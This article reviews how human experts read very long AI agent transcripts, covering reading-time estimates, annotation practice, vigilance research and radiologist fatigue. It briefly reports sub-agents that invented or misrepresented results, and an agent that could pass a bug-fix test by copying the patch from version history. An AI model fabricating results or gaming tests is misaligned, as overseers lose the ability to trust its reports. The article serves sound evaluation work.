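# Reviewer fatigue and reading strategies for very long AI agent transcripts

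## What a long agent transcript contains and how long it takes to read

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal in many steps, using tools such as a command line, a web browser or a file editor, with little human help. The software around the model records the run in a transcript, which contains the instructions, the agent's messages and visible reasoning, its calls to tools, and whatever the tools returned. Organisations that test agents ask human experts, called reviewers, to read transcripts and grade the agent's decisions, for example on whether it chose a sensible method, noticed that an experiment had failed, or dropped a good idea too early.

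A reviewer can read the whole transcript of a ten-minute task in one sitting, but agents now work for days, and a single run can produce as many words as a hundred novels. Reviewers who read it all may tire and miss faults they would have caught earlier. Reviewers who skim may grade an agent on the pages they happened to see. With reading strategies, reviewers try to limit both problems by planning what to read and in which order, and by using aids such as search, timelines and summaries.

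Grading only the end result would be quicker, but very different runs can produce the same result. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, give the example of an agent that fixes a bug. The agent may have understood the problem or copied the patch from the project's version history, and the test passes either way.

### The parts of the record

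Kirgis and colleagues divide a transcript into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs are everything the agent has before it acts: the task and its constraints, the list of tools, the stopping conditions, and any standing instructions to the model. The test's designers write some of these, the scaffold (the software that runs the model in a loop and connects it to its tools) adds others, and the model's provider may add more, so working out exactly what the agent saw can take some effort.

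The execution is a loop in which the model writes an output, often with reasoning, and usually calls a tool. The tool's result or error message goes back to the model, which writes the next output, and this repeats until the agent finishes or hits a limit. A turn is one output of the agent, together with the tool calls it contains. Some runs have a handful of turns and others have thousands. Kirgis and colleagues use "outputs" to mean the final submission and its grading, and they want the record to include the grader's instructions and decision because graders also make mistakes.

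Two features of long runs complicate this loop. First, the main agent, or orchestrator, can hand part of the work to sub-agents, each with its own instructions and its own stretch of transcript. Second, a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when the history grows too long, the scaffold replaces the earlier part with a shorter version. After this step, called context compaction, the agent continues from the shorter version, though the reviewer may still have the original.

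### The shadow evaluations of 2026

Two experiments produced transcripts of this kind and also show how easily two sorts of review get confused. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central research questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet made public. They gave each question to an agent and asked it to write a paper of the same standard. They call this a shadow evaluation because the agent works on a question that people have already studied, without seeing their work. One question, "Personas", was whether researchers can break a language model's personality into traits and control these by changing the model's weights. The other, "TabPFN", was how to raise an alarm when a model for tabular data becomes materially less accurate on new data.

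Each agent had $3,000 of model use, GPU credits, a virtual machine and access to the open web. Each had six days, including a one-day extension that the team granted near the original deadline. Both main runs used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold.

The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the finished manuscripts on a conference review form. They gave the Personas manuscript 2 out of 6 and the TabPFN manuscript 1 out of 6. They knew the subject very well after months of work on the same questions, but they were grading a paper of about ten pages.

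The study team read the logs as a separate task, which took over a hundred hours according to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), the team's essay about the study. Two core team members led the work, seven other people contributed, and they used AI tools for some of it. The study's explanation of why the agents failed, including five recurring failure modes, is based mainly on this reading.

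The difference matters for anyone who cites the study as expert grading of an agent's decisions. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the TabPFN manuscript, objected that the agent had tried a few signals without success and then concluded that no usable signal existed, which Nguyen called "a huge leap". Nguyen could see that in the manuscript, but only someone reading the log could see that the agent had dropped all six of its approaches within the first fourteen hours and never changed course afterwards. The scores of 2 and 1 rate the papers, while the judgements about dropped approaches come from the log readers, who had no comparable form to fill in and who, as Kirgis and colleagues concede, may have spotted failures more readily where they expected them.

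### What a grader of decisions has to find

A decision point is a place in the transcript where the agent chose, changed or dropped a course of action. The reviewer has to judge each one, and to do so fairly needs to know what options and information the agent had at that moment and what it did next.

A reviewer who opens the TabPFN agent's transcript at the turn where it announces its move to a paper with a purely negative result finds a tidy justification, but little about the agent's options, the information it had or what happened next. Some of its options are in the opening instructions and the list of tools. It could start a sub-agent with a clean context to try afresh, and it could check its remaining time and money whenever it liked. The information it had is in the results of the failed experiments, which used artificially shifted data and which the study team considered too weak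 to settle the matter. After the move, the agent wrote a long series of drafts. The AI reviewers returned "Weak Reject" in all ten rounds of review and revision, and the agent finished with 59% of its model budget unspent.

The reviewer also knows how the run ended, which the agent didn't know when it made its choices. A later failure is weak evidence that an earlier choice was bad, so the reviewer has to reconstruct the situation from the record up to that turn. Compactions make this harder. The shadow-evaluation agents acknowledged early on how long they were supposed to explore but later ignored the rule, and Kirgis and colleagues attribute such lapses partly to what happened to the agents' context during compaction. Anyone grading the lapse will want to know whether the rule was still in the agent's context. Agents also lost accumulated context when a software fault crashed their sessions,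 because the team's repair restarted them with a short note about the error and a pointer to the project files. This happened 14 times in the TabPFN run and five times in the Personas run.

Transcripts sometimes omit information the agent had. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, tried to trace how sub-agents in a TabPFN run used one another's files. They found that fuller records of file versions, what agents read, and what sub-agents sent back would have made the tracing easier. They also warn that an orchestrator's instruction to a sub-agent shows what the sub-agent was supposed to do, which may differ from what it did.

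### The size of one run

Transect is a program that puts the events of a long run on a timeline and has language models label them. Pilditch and colleagues used it to analyse the TabPFN run, which contains 580 orchestrator outputs with 554 tool calls, 79 sub-agent deployments, 57 messages from the human operator and 8 context compactions. The agents generated almost 13 million tokens, 89% of them from sub-agents. A token is the unit in which language models read and write text, and is on average about three quarters of an English word.

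That leaves about 1.4 million tokens for the orchestrator, or some 1,850 words per turn, and an average of nearly 150,000 tokens for each sub-agent deployment. Pilditch and colleagues counted 131 separately logged sessions that took part in file sharing, including sub-agents, scheduled tasks and the main chat. They also counted 922 recorded cases in which one session opened a file that another had written. Someone who reads the sub-agent logs one after another will therefore keep coming across files that were written in other sessions.

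This may not be the run that the TabPFN author graded. Pilditch and colleagues name the model as Claude Opus 4.7, whereas the shadow-evaluation paper gives Opus 4.8 for its main runs and pilots. Pilditch and colleagues also count 46 references in the agent's paper, while Kirgis and colleagues count 36, although both count 69 in the human paper. An error in the model's name or a different draft could explain some of these differences. Until they are resolved, the token counts can't be assumed to describe the same run as the hours, budgets and scores, which come from the other analysis.

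### The arithmetic of reading

The best general figure for reading speed comes from *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019), a review of 190 studies with 18,573 participants. Adults reading English non-fiction silently average 238 words a minute, and most fall between 175 and 300. The often-quoted average of 300 is too high. These studies measured ordinary reading, not the review of agent transcripts.

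The calculation is tokens × 0.75 ÷ 238 ÷ 60, which gives hours.

| Tokens | Words | Hours at 238 words a minute | Hours at 300 and at 175 words a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65,000 | 48,750 | 3.4 | 2.7 and 4.6 |
| 300,000 | 225,000 | 16 | 12.5 and 21 |
| 1,000,000 | 750,000 | 53 | 42 and 71 |
| 13,000,000 | 9,750,000 | 680 | 540 and 930 |

The top row is about the average length of a failed run in *SearchAuditor* (2026), a study of search agents. Its annotation team considered unguided end-to-end reading prohibitively slow even at that length. The bottom row is the TabPFN run, which would take 680 hours to read, or seventeen weeks at forty hours a week. The orchestrator's share alone would take about 75 hours.

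These reading times may be too low for grading. Many of the classic reading tests were very short, and the psychologist Miles Tinker usually gave readers only 1.75 minutes. In a rare half-hour session, his readers kept up 317 words a minute, but the texts were easy enough for sixth-graders. Other tests in Brysbaert's review are closer to a reviewer's work, because students had to find the word that did not fit in each paragraph, and the paragraphs were at college level. Students read 212 words a minute on one of these tests. On another, they read 154 words a minute in 1928 and 130 in 1978. At 130 words a minute, the 65,000-token transcript would take over six hours to read, and the TabPFN run would take 1,250 hours.

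The estimate can be too high or too low for code and tool output. Much of what tools return, such as installation messages, progress bars and repeated printouts of the same file, needs only a glance. A long file path or a string of random characters can use dozens of tokens, but a reader takes it in as one thing, so counting three quarters of a word per token overestimates the amount of reading. But nobody can read a function at 238 words a minute and also tell whether it lets test data leak into training. A 200-token table of results may take a reviewer ten minutes if the verdict depends on one number in it. Agents' prose is also hard to read. David Africa, who reviewed the Personas manuscript, called it "dense and heavily hedged".

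Pilditch and colleagues give 13 million generated tokens for the whole run, but their breakdown by activity adds up to 14.5 million tokens of "new work", which would take 760 hours to read. If either figure covers only what the models wrote, the text that tools returned adds to the total.

The 680-hour estimate is rough but useful, because the conclusion holds even if the estimate is far off. If nine tenths of the record needed no reading, the remaining tenth would still take 68 hours. A hundred hours of steady reading would cover about 1.9 million tokens, or 15% of a run this size, and the study comprised five runs. Unless the other logs were far shorter, the study team must have read selectively, relied on software for much of the material, or both.

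### How long annotators have taken

Some research groups have published how long their annotators spent on agent transcripts, and the times are much shorter than the arithmetic suggests.

For *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), four people with experience in software engineering and debugging marked the errors in 148 transcripts from GAIA, a set of questions that require searching the web, and SWE-bench, a set of software repairs. They went through the steps in order, noted each error's place, type, evidence, description and severity, and then rated the whole run. This took 30 minutes on average for a GAIA transcript and 40 for a SWE-bench one. Four rounds of verification, at 20 minutes each, brought the totals to about 110 and 120 minutes. Other authors have since cited the 120-minute figure as the time it takes to annotate one SWE-bench transcript, but it includes all four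 verification rounds, and no single reader spent that long.

The transcripts averaged about 287,000 tokens for GAIA and 617,000 for SWE-bench. Reading them in full during the first pass would have required a speed of about 7,200 words a minute for GAIA and 11,600 for SWE-bench. Brysbaert, citing earlier work on speed reading, reports that understanding suffers badly above about 1,000 words a minute. The averages can mislead because a few GAIA transcripts ran to millions of tokens, but at 238 words a minute even the shortest GAIA transcript would take 66 minutes to read, and the shortest SWE-bench transcript more than six hours.

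So nobody read the raw files in full. It is harder to say whether the annotators read everything that mattered. Deshpande and colleagues counted tokens in the raw data files, which contain identifiers, timestamps and settings, and files of this kind often store the whole conversation again with every call to the model. The text that a person would need to read may be a small fraction of the total. A SWE-bench transcript had about 33 steps, so the annotators spent about 74 seconds on each step on average, enough to read 290 words at an ordinary pace without taking notes. That may be enough time for a short command and its result, but it is barely enough for a screen of code.

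The verification rounds changed between 5% and 6% of the steps in the transcripts checked, which Deshpande and colleagues take as a sign of high agreement. It does suggest high agreement, but a verifier with 20 minutes will probably skip much of what the first annotator skipped, and the percentage doesn't include errors in passages neither of them read. The annotators also did not check anything outside the transcript, such as the web pages an agent had visited. The researchers note that doing so would have taken longer.

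The second set of times comes from a narrower task. In *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) had language models flag suspected errors in the work of customer-service and data-science agents. Three professional data scientists then judged whether each flag was right, averaging 20 minutes per customer-service transcript and 30 per data-science transcript. They could see the whole transcript but did not have to look for errors the models had missed, a design chosen because a full search is more burdensome. *Counsel* charts steps per transcript and tokens per step but does not give total lengths, so we can't calculate a reading speed. At a normal pace, the reviewers could have read a full transcript in those average times only if it was under about 6,300 tokens for customer service or 9,500 for data science.

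A third project also suggests that annotators spend roughly a minute per step on runs of this length. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that three experts each took about 31 minutes per run when runs averaged 33 steps, and 14 minutes when they averaged 8. At about a minute per step, reviewing the TabPFN orchestrator's 580 turns would take nine or ten hours. But those turns average 1,850 words each, and a reviewer reads 238 words per minute, so in that time the reviewer would leave almost nine tenths of the orchestrator's text unread, along with all of the sub-agents' text.

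### Reading everything, reading a part, or dividing the work

A review team therefore has to decide how much of the transcript anyone will read before it decides who grades what.

Reading the whole transcript is the most reliable way to establish that an agent never did something, such as return to a discarded hypothesis. For the TabPFN run, this takes one expert four months, and having a second person check the first doubles the working time. Pilditch and colleagues point out that reviewers' time cannot keep up with the volume of transcripts and the pace of model releases. After four months, the developer may well have replaced the model under review. Reading short runs in full is manageable but still takes considerable time. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, three experts each read all 289 runs, which took them 346 hours in total.

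Reading only a part takes less time, and the orchestrator's 75 hours are the obvious part to choose. The reviewer then sees the sub-agents' work mostly through what they reported back, which can be wrong. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which sub-agents in the shadow evaluations invented or misrepresented results. The orchestrator caught all five, but someone would have to read the sub-agents' own records to find out whether it missed any others.

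How much this matters depends on the purpose of the review. In their paper on log analysis, Kirgis and colleagues discuss an evaluator who wants to know whether a coding agent ever deleted a database. A few confirmed cases answer that question and are easy to confirm, so the evaluator should focus on not missing any. Grading research decisions is harder because the fault is often something the agent left out. The Personas agent, for instance, had planned at least 36 hours of exploration and stopped after five. A reviewer who reads only a sample of turns can easily miss that, since each turn may look fine on its own.

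Ten readers would get through 680 hours of reading in just under two weeks, at 68 hours each. The total reading time stays the same, and the team also needs time for training and settling disagreements. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three annotators divided a set of failed runs and marked where they were unsure. They then discussed the alternatives until all three agreed, and afterward checked samples of each other's work.

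Without that effort, the result depends heavily on who reads each run. For *LongRCA Bench* (2026), 22 graduate students looked for the step where each failed run went wrong, after a calibration round on 100 runs and with factual summaries for navigation. When two students read the same run, they named the same step in 40.3% of pairs and steps more than 20 apart in 38.1%. Most runs had only one reader, so disagreements like these could not be detected. *Failure as a Process* (2026) reports much better agreement on command-line coding agents, with Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect) between 0.78 and 0.94. However, its runs averaged only about 35 steps, and the annotators worked from a draft written by a language model, which may have increased their agreement.

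In all these projects, each reader had whole runs. Splitting a single run among readers may separate related events, so that one reader sees the options, another the failed experiment and a third the consequences. If a team has to split a run, the boundaries between sub-agents are the most natural place, since each sub-agent starts from an instruction and usually ends with a report. An average sub-agent's transcript would take a little under eight hours to read. Somebody would still have to spend the 75 hours reading the orchestrator's transcript to know which of the 79 reports had influenced which decision.

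## How attention declines during long stretches of checking

Reviewing a long transcript takes many hours, and the reviewer may find nothing to report for long stretches. Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied people who watch for rare events over long periods. They usually find that people detect fewer of these events as time goes on, a decline called the vigilance decrement. Nearly all the evidence comes from laboratory tasks with clocks, lights, tones or letters, and no experiment described below used agent transcripts.

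### Mackworth's clock test

During the Second World War, British radar operators flew over the Bay of Biscay looking for German submarines. They were well trained and had every reason to try hard, but the longer a watch lasted, the more often they missed the submarines' radar blips. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate, and in 1948 he published experiments using a simple imitation of the task. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes a six-inch pointer that moved around a plain white surface, one step a second. Observers had to report when it occasionally skipped a step.

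Shalev counts 12 skips in 20 minutes, while Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* gives about 12 per half-hour. At either rate, at most one step in a hundred was a skip. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a US National Research Council chapter on tank crews, puts the loss in detections at about 10 percent after the first half-hour. The decline was slower over the remaining three half-hours of the session.

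Later studies also found that most of the decline comes early. In *Predicting Human Performance III*, Teichner (1972) pooled 37 studies of simple visual signals and concluded that the loss of attention was small and essentially complete after about 35 minutes. Losses were larger when the eyes had to follow something moving. Teichner attributed the difference to eye fatigue, so part of the drop on a clock test may have little to do with attention. Many of the studies reported detections only in blocks of 10 to 30 minutes, so their results don't show how detection changed within the first few minutes.

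Mackworth tried several ways of keeping people alert. Observers who took a 30-minute break after their first half-hour recovered completely. Others had to listen for a telephone while they watched the clock. They did worse overall, but after an hour they received their only call, which encouraged them to try harder, and they improved sharply without a rest. Shalev describes the call as a motivating message. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of research, treat it as an interruption and note that urging people to be attentive had no effect.

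### Why people detect less

One explanation, which Joel Warm, Raja Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews argued for in 2008, is that vigilance is hard work and uses up mental resources faster than people can replace them. If so, a transcript reader should do worst after demanding stretches, such as checking an analysis script line by line, and should need a real rest to recover.

Other researchers think attention declines because the task is monotonous and gives people too little to do, so their minds wander. If they are right, the reader would miss the most in the dull parts, such as the tenth near-identical draft of a paper, and switching to more interesting material could help as much as a break.

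Robert Kurzban and colleagues proposed in 2013 that the feeling of effort reflects the value of whatever else a person could be doing with the same attention. On this view, a reviewer's attention slips because grading seems less worthwhile than the alternatives, not because some mental resource runs out. This might happen when the reviewer doubts that anyone will use the grades, and attention should return when the stakes go up.

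The evidence is mixed on whether depletion explains the decline. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes several results that fit depletion. Performance falls faster when more background events appear each minute, even if the share of signals stays the same. When Jerison asked people to monitor three displays at once, the decline began with the first signal. But Adams and colleagues had people monitor between 6 and 36 sources for several hours and found little or no decline, although the observers missed signals throughout. Warm's own group got a similar result in 1984 by making a task more mentally demanding. Loeb and colleagues then found that extra demand helps only up to a fairly low level, beyond which the decline returns.

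Depletion alone also doesn't easily explain the effect of feedback. In *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, people worked for 18 minutes with or without regular reports on how they were doing. Their ability to tell signals from other events fell in both groups, but the decline had an effect size of 1.09 without feedback and 0.40 with it. Feedback doesn't provide rest, though it may relieve boredom or make the task seem more worthwhile. Rest doesn't always bring full recovery either. In *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time*, people still did worse in the ten minutes after a break than in their first ten minutes. None of these experiments varied what else people could have been doing, which a direct test of Kurzban's account would require.

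Klein and Feltmate conclude that attention declines for several reasons at once, to different degrees in different tasks. A reviewer who loses focus may therefore need different material if they are reading yet another draft, or may need to stop if they have been checking code for two hours.

### Sensitivity and criterion

A reviewer who reports fewer faults may have become worse at telling faulty decisions from sound ones, or may tell them apart as well as before but want more evidence before reporting a fault. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) points out that either change can affect the detection rate, so the rate alone can't show which has happened.

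Signal detection theory separates the two. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well the reviewer can tell a fault from sound work. The criterion, written c, is how much evidence the reviewer wants before reporting a fault. Both come from the hit rate H, which is the share of real faults that the reviewer reports, and the false-alarm rate F, which is the share of sound decisions that the reviewer wrongly reports as faults:

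d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(10%) is −1.28. A d′ of zero means the reviewer is guessing. A positive c means the reviewer leans towards calling decisions sound.

In this example with invented numbers, a reviewer grades 200 decisions early in a session and another 200 later, with 20 faulty decisions in each batch. Early on, the reviewer catches 80% of the faults and wrongly criticises 10% of the sound decisions. That gives d′ = 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12 and c = −½ × (0.84 − 1.28) = 0.22. The other two rows show different possible results for the later batch.

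| Invented case | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the session | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Later, more cautious | 65% | 4% | 2.14 | 0.68 |
| Later, less able to discriminate | 70% | 17% | 1.48 | 0.21 |

The cautious reviewer now misses seven faults instead of four but can tell faults from sound decisions as well as before. The reviewer also wrongly criticises about seven decisions instead of 18, so each reported fault is more likely to be real. Someone who checked only the reported faults would think the reviewer had improved.

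This reviewer already has the information but needs to report more of it, so a team can help by lowering the threshold for reporting a fault. It can ask for doubtful cases along with a confidence rating, or explain the harm a missed fault would cause.

That doesn't work for the reviewer whose sensitivity has fallen. With a d′ of 1.48, returning to 80% hits would raise false alarms to 26%, or about 47 of the 180 sound decisions. This reviewer needs something that restores the ability to tell sound decisions from unsound ones, such as rest or clearer material, or a second reader.

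A more cautious criterion may also come from changed expectations rather than tiredness. Klein and Feltmate describe the idea that observers start out expecting too many signals and lower their expectations when few appear. An analysis of 30 published studies supported this idea. A reviewer who has just read fifty sound decisions might hesitate to fault the next one even when fully rested.

### The dispute over which one changes

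Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about why people detect fewer signals as a watch goes on, as Klein and Feltmate recount. That year, Broadbent and Gregory attributed the change to the criterion, which is how much evidence observers need before they report a signal. J. Mackworth and Taylor, using a clock hand that occasionally paused, found a fall in d′, which measures how well observers distinguish signals from non-signals.

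In 1979 Parasuraman suggested that both explanations could be right. Sensitivity fell only when events came quickly and people had to compare each one with a standard in memory, such as the normal loudness of a tone. In one of his experiments, hits and false alarms both declined in every condition, which suggests that people grew more cautious whatever the task. But in 1995 See and colleagues pooled 138 conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity declined in the great majority, with an average effect size of 0.71. It also declined in tasks other than the ones Parasuraman had singled out.

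Thomson and colleagues replied that growing caution can look like a loss of sensitivity. People make almost no false alarms in easy tasks, so their false alarms can hardly fall when they become more cautious, even if their hits do. Suppose a reviewer wrongly criticises none of 40 sound decisions, both early and late in a session. d′ can't be calculated from a false-alarm rate of zero, so analysts often replace the zero with 1/(2N), here 1.25%. If hits then fall from 80% to 65%, d′ appears to drop from 3.08 to 2.63, even if the reviewer has only become more cautious. Anyone who calculates d′ from a few dozen graded decisions is likely to run into this problem.

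Thomson and colleagues tested their argument by asking people to respond to words for four-legged animals. For one group, they mixed in names of other animals, which drew more false alarms. When they analysed only the responses to the targets and these lures, the criterion shifted but sensitivity did not fall. Fraulini and colleagues criticised the argument and the methods, and Klein and Feltmate agree that the paper ignores much of the earlier research.

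Newer studies vary the strength of the signal, which lets researchers also estimate lapses, the moments when the observer isn't attending at all. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) reports that one such study found a more cautious criterion, lower sensitivity and more lapses. Later studies using the same approach confirmed only the criterion shift and the increase in lapses. Klein and Feltmate still think it would be wrong to dismiss sensitivity loss altogether.

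For transcript review, the better-supported worries are that reviewers grow more reluctant to report faults and that their attention occasionally lapses. A reviewer who wants more evidence of a fault will grade the agent more leniently. A real decline in the ability to tell faults from sound work seems most plausible when the reviewer has to rely on memory, such as when judging a decision on day four against a plan from the opening turns. That is an extrapolation from experiments with tones and lights, but keeping the plan open beside the transcript is an easy precaution.

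### Missing what is rare

People miss rare targets more often than common ones even when they aren't tired. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated this low-prevalence effect in 2005. When they cut the share of trials containing a target from 50% to 1%, misses rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Later experiments found the effect in searches for letters, driving hazards, threats in baggage scans and abnormalities in mammograms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained observers can miss 40% or more of targets when they appear in 10% of trials or fewer.

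*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, searchers' criterion for reporting one was more cautious by 1.80 standard deviations, while their sensitivity showed no reliable change. Professional searchers did not differ reliably from novices. The average may be too high, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts and the team had usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons. The shift is large enough, though, that there would still be an effect even if the average were considerably inflated.

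A leading account of the effect is that when targets are rare, people want more evidence before they call something a target and also stop looking sooner. A transcript reader who stopped sooner would move on to the next turn after a glance.

Mind wandering may explain much of this. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from 60 people who looked for a letter T among Ls, with a target in either 10% or 50% of trials. After a quarter of the trials, participants reported whether they had been thinking about something else. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the effect of targets being rare. Dewis and colleagues do not claim that it explains everything, partly because some competing statistical models fitted almost equally well. The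 result supports the monotony account, at least for a simple search of 1,420 trials.

Feedback may also affect whether reviewers become more cautious. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift toward caution when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, presumably because the feedback kept confirming that targets were rare. Reviewers of agent transcripts seldom get such feedback. Without it, people who sort items one at a time can become less cautious. Levari and colleagues found that as one category became rarer, people began to count more borderline cases as belonging to it. A reviewer who has found no serious faults for hours might similarly start marking down trivial ones. Grading a decision resembles this kind of sorting at least as much as it resembles searching for a rare target, so it isn't certain which way reviewers will drift.

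This matters because a transcript may contain few consequential decisions. If, hypothetically, six of the TabPFN orchestrator's 580 outputs determined the result, a reviewer reading every turn would be looking for targets with a prevalence of about 1%. A reviewer who first listed the decision points and then judged only those would see a much higher share of faults, but would not judge anything left off the list.

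In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people looking for several targets at once were better at finding each one the more often it appeared. A reviewer with a checklist of faults may therefore get good at spotting common coding errors but keep missing rare fabricated results.

The low-prevalence effect is also hard to remove. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including having people work in pairs and forcing slower answers. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and they also raised false alarms. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reduced misses by inserting known targets, but mainly for the kind of target they had inserted. Planting errors in transcripts could likewise help reviewers catch mainly the kinds of error that were planted.

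### From the clock to the transcript

A bad decision stays in the transcript, unlike a skipped step on Mackworth's clock, which is gone in a second. Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detections don't decline when the signal remains in view. Readers also set their own pace, so they need not face the rapid stream of events that can reduce sensitivity in the laboratory. Both differences suggest the classic decline should be weaker in transcript review.

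The low-prevalence effect, in which people miss rare targets more often than common ones, is more likely to carry over to transcript review. Dewis and colleagues found it even though each display stayed on the screen until the person answered. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between searches with and without time limits. People who set their own pace are under no time pressure, but they can also move on too early.

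Reading an agent's reasoning is more interesting than watching a pointer, and the experiments with complex displays give some reason to expect attention to decline more slowly, though nobody has shown this for long technical prose. The studies that See and colleagues pooled include 39 conditions with letters, digits or other symbols, but a typical task was to spot a zero among blurry digits. Hemmerich and colleagues distinguish vigilance, as on an empty highway, from the more intense sustained attention that city traffic requires. A transcript can require either, since pages of installation messages may be followed by an experiment whose interpretation determines the rest of the run.

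Reviewers also stop to make judgements. Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the decline in detections. Stopping to enter a grade might have a similar effect, but this is conjecture. Grading is work, and the people in that experiment didn't have to keep an agent's argument in mind across the interruption.

People are more likely to borrow the half-hour figure than anything else in this research, but it has little support for transcripts. The figure describes simple signals arriving at a pace the observer can't control, over sessions of about two hours. Field studies of radiologists and examiners are a better guide to how long a reviewer should read at a stretch.

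Sensitivity and criterion can be applied to any judgement of whether a decision was faulty, but calculating them requires knowing which decisions were faulty. In a clock test, the experimenter knows when the pointer skipped. Readers of agent transcripts often disagree about which step was faulty, as they did in *LongRCA Bench*, so what looks like a reviewer's miss may be a difference of opinion.

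The theory is least useful for faults of omission, such as the Personas agent's abandoned exploration, because a signal in these experiments always appears at a particular time and place. A reviewer could read every turn with full attention and still miss such a fault by not comparing the plan with the hours the agent actually spent.

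## How long to read at a stretch

Radiologists and university graders resemble transcript reviewers more than people watching a clock do, because they spend hours making expert judgements that affect real outcomes. But they judge many short, separate items rather than one long, connected record. None of the studies below used agent transcripts.

Discussions of reviewer fatigue often confuse three effects. Reviewers may become less accurate (lower sensitivity, or d′). They may speed up and become more lenient or harsher during a session, even if d′ stays the same. Their standard may also shift because of what they have just graded, so an average decision looks poor after several good ones. Rest should help with lost accuracy, but a rested reviewer can still apply a standard that has shifted.

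### Two hours of reading mammograms

In the English breast screening programme, two readers examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for further tests. They work in batches and find cancer in fewer than one woman in a hundred. In *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (2016), Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues tested whether readers tire within a batch. In half of the batches, the second reader read the mammograms in the same order as the first. In the other half, the second reader reversed the order so that the two readers would be freshest for different women.

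The trial covered 1.19 million women and 360 readers at 46 centres. Readers found cancer in 0.88% of women when they read a batch in different orders and 0.87% when they read it in the same order, a difference well within chance. They also disagreed with each other about equally often in both groups. This is good evidence against a large loss of attention within a batch, but the batches were short. The median batch held 35 women, and reading 40 cases takes only 20 to 30 minutes.

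The share of women recalled by a single reader fell from 6.4% at the start of a batch to 4.6% by the fortieth woman, while the rate of cancers found stayed level.

Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, used the same trial's records to study longer sessions. They joined batches that a reader had worked through without a break, defined as at least 20 minutes without entering a decision. The share of cancers caught did not fall over 200 consecutive women, which took most readers more than two hours. This time the team also counted cancers found in the three years after screening. The recall rate fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, and the average time per woman fell from 74 seconds to 55. Both declines also appeared when readers took the women in reverse order, so easier cases late in the batch can't explain them.

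Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe this as an improvement in accuracy because readers sent fewer healthy women for tests. But d′ did not change. The readers wanted more evidence before recalling a woman, and they stopped looking sooner.

Norwegian readers also became more cautious and missed more cancers. *Does it matter for the radiologists’ performance* (Backmann, Larsen and colleagues, 2021) analysed 2.9 million readings by 148 radiologists. The first two columns of figures below come from the paper's model, and the last two give d′ and the criterion c, calculated from those figures.

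| Position since last break | Cancers caught | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 88.6% | 5.2% | 2.83 | 0.21 |
| 150th | 85.9% | 4.1% | 2.82 | 0.33 |
| 300th | 82.4% | 3.2% | 2.78 | 0.46 |

Almost all of the loss comes from growing caution. The calculation is rough because it uses averages across radiologists. Backmann and colleagues also counted a cancer as missed only if the other reader had flagged it, which leaves out cancers that both missed.

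Readers who became stricter about recalling women missed more cancers in Norway but not, detectably, in England. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest this may be because English readers recall women on very slight signs, so a stricter threshold mostly spares healthy women. By the same reasoning, a transcript reviewer who begins by flagging every oddity could become stricter without missing many real faults, but one who flags only clear faults from the start would soon miss real ones by becoming stricter.

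These results also cast doubt on some existing rules for breaks. British guidance for cervical screening calls for a break every 10 to 15 minutes, and European rules for airport baggage screening call for one every 20 to 30. In one airport study that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe, screeners who could work for up to an hour and choose their own breaks caught as many simulated threats as those who stopped after 20 minutes. Detection did decline over time when the bags came quickly, but transcript reviewers don't face that pressure.

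### After a full working day

There is better evidence that accuracy falls by the end of a working day. In *Long radiology workdays reduce detection and accommodation accuracy* (2010), Krupinski, Berbaum and colleagues had 40 radiologists and trainees look for fractures in 60 bone examinations, once before a day of clinical reading and once after it. They measured accuracy as the area under the curve, which is the chance that a reader rates a random fractured case as more suspicious than a random intact one. Accuracy fell from 0.885 before the day's work to 0.852 after it. On the usual assumptions, d′ (sensitivity) fell from about 1.7 to 1.5, so the readers' growing caution alone would not explain the drop.

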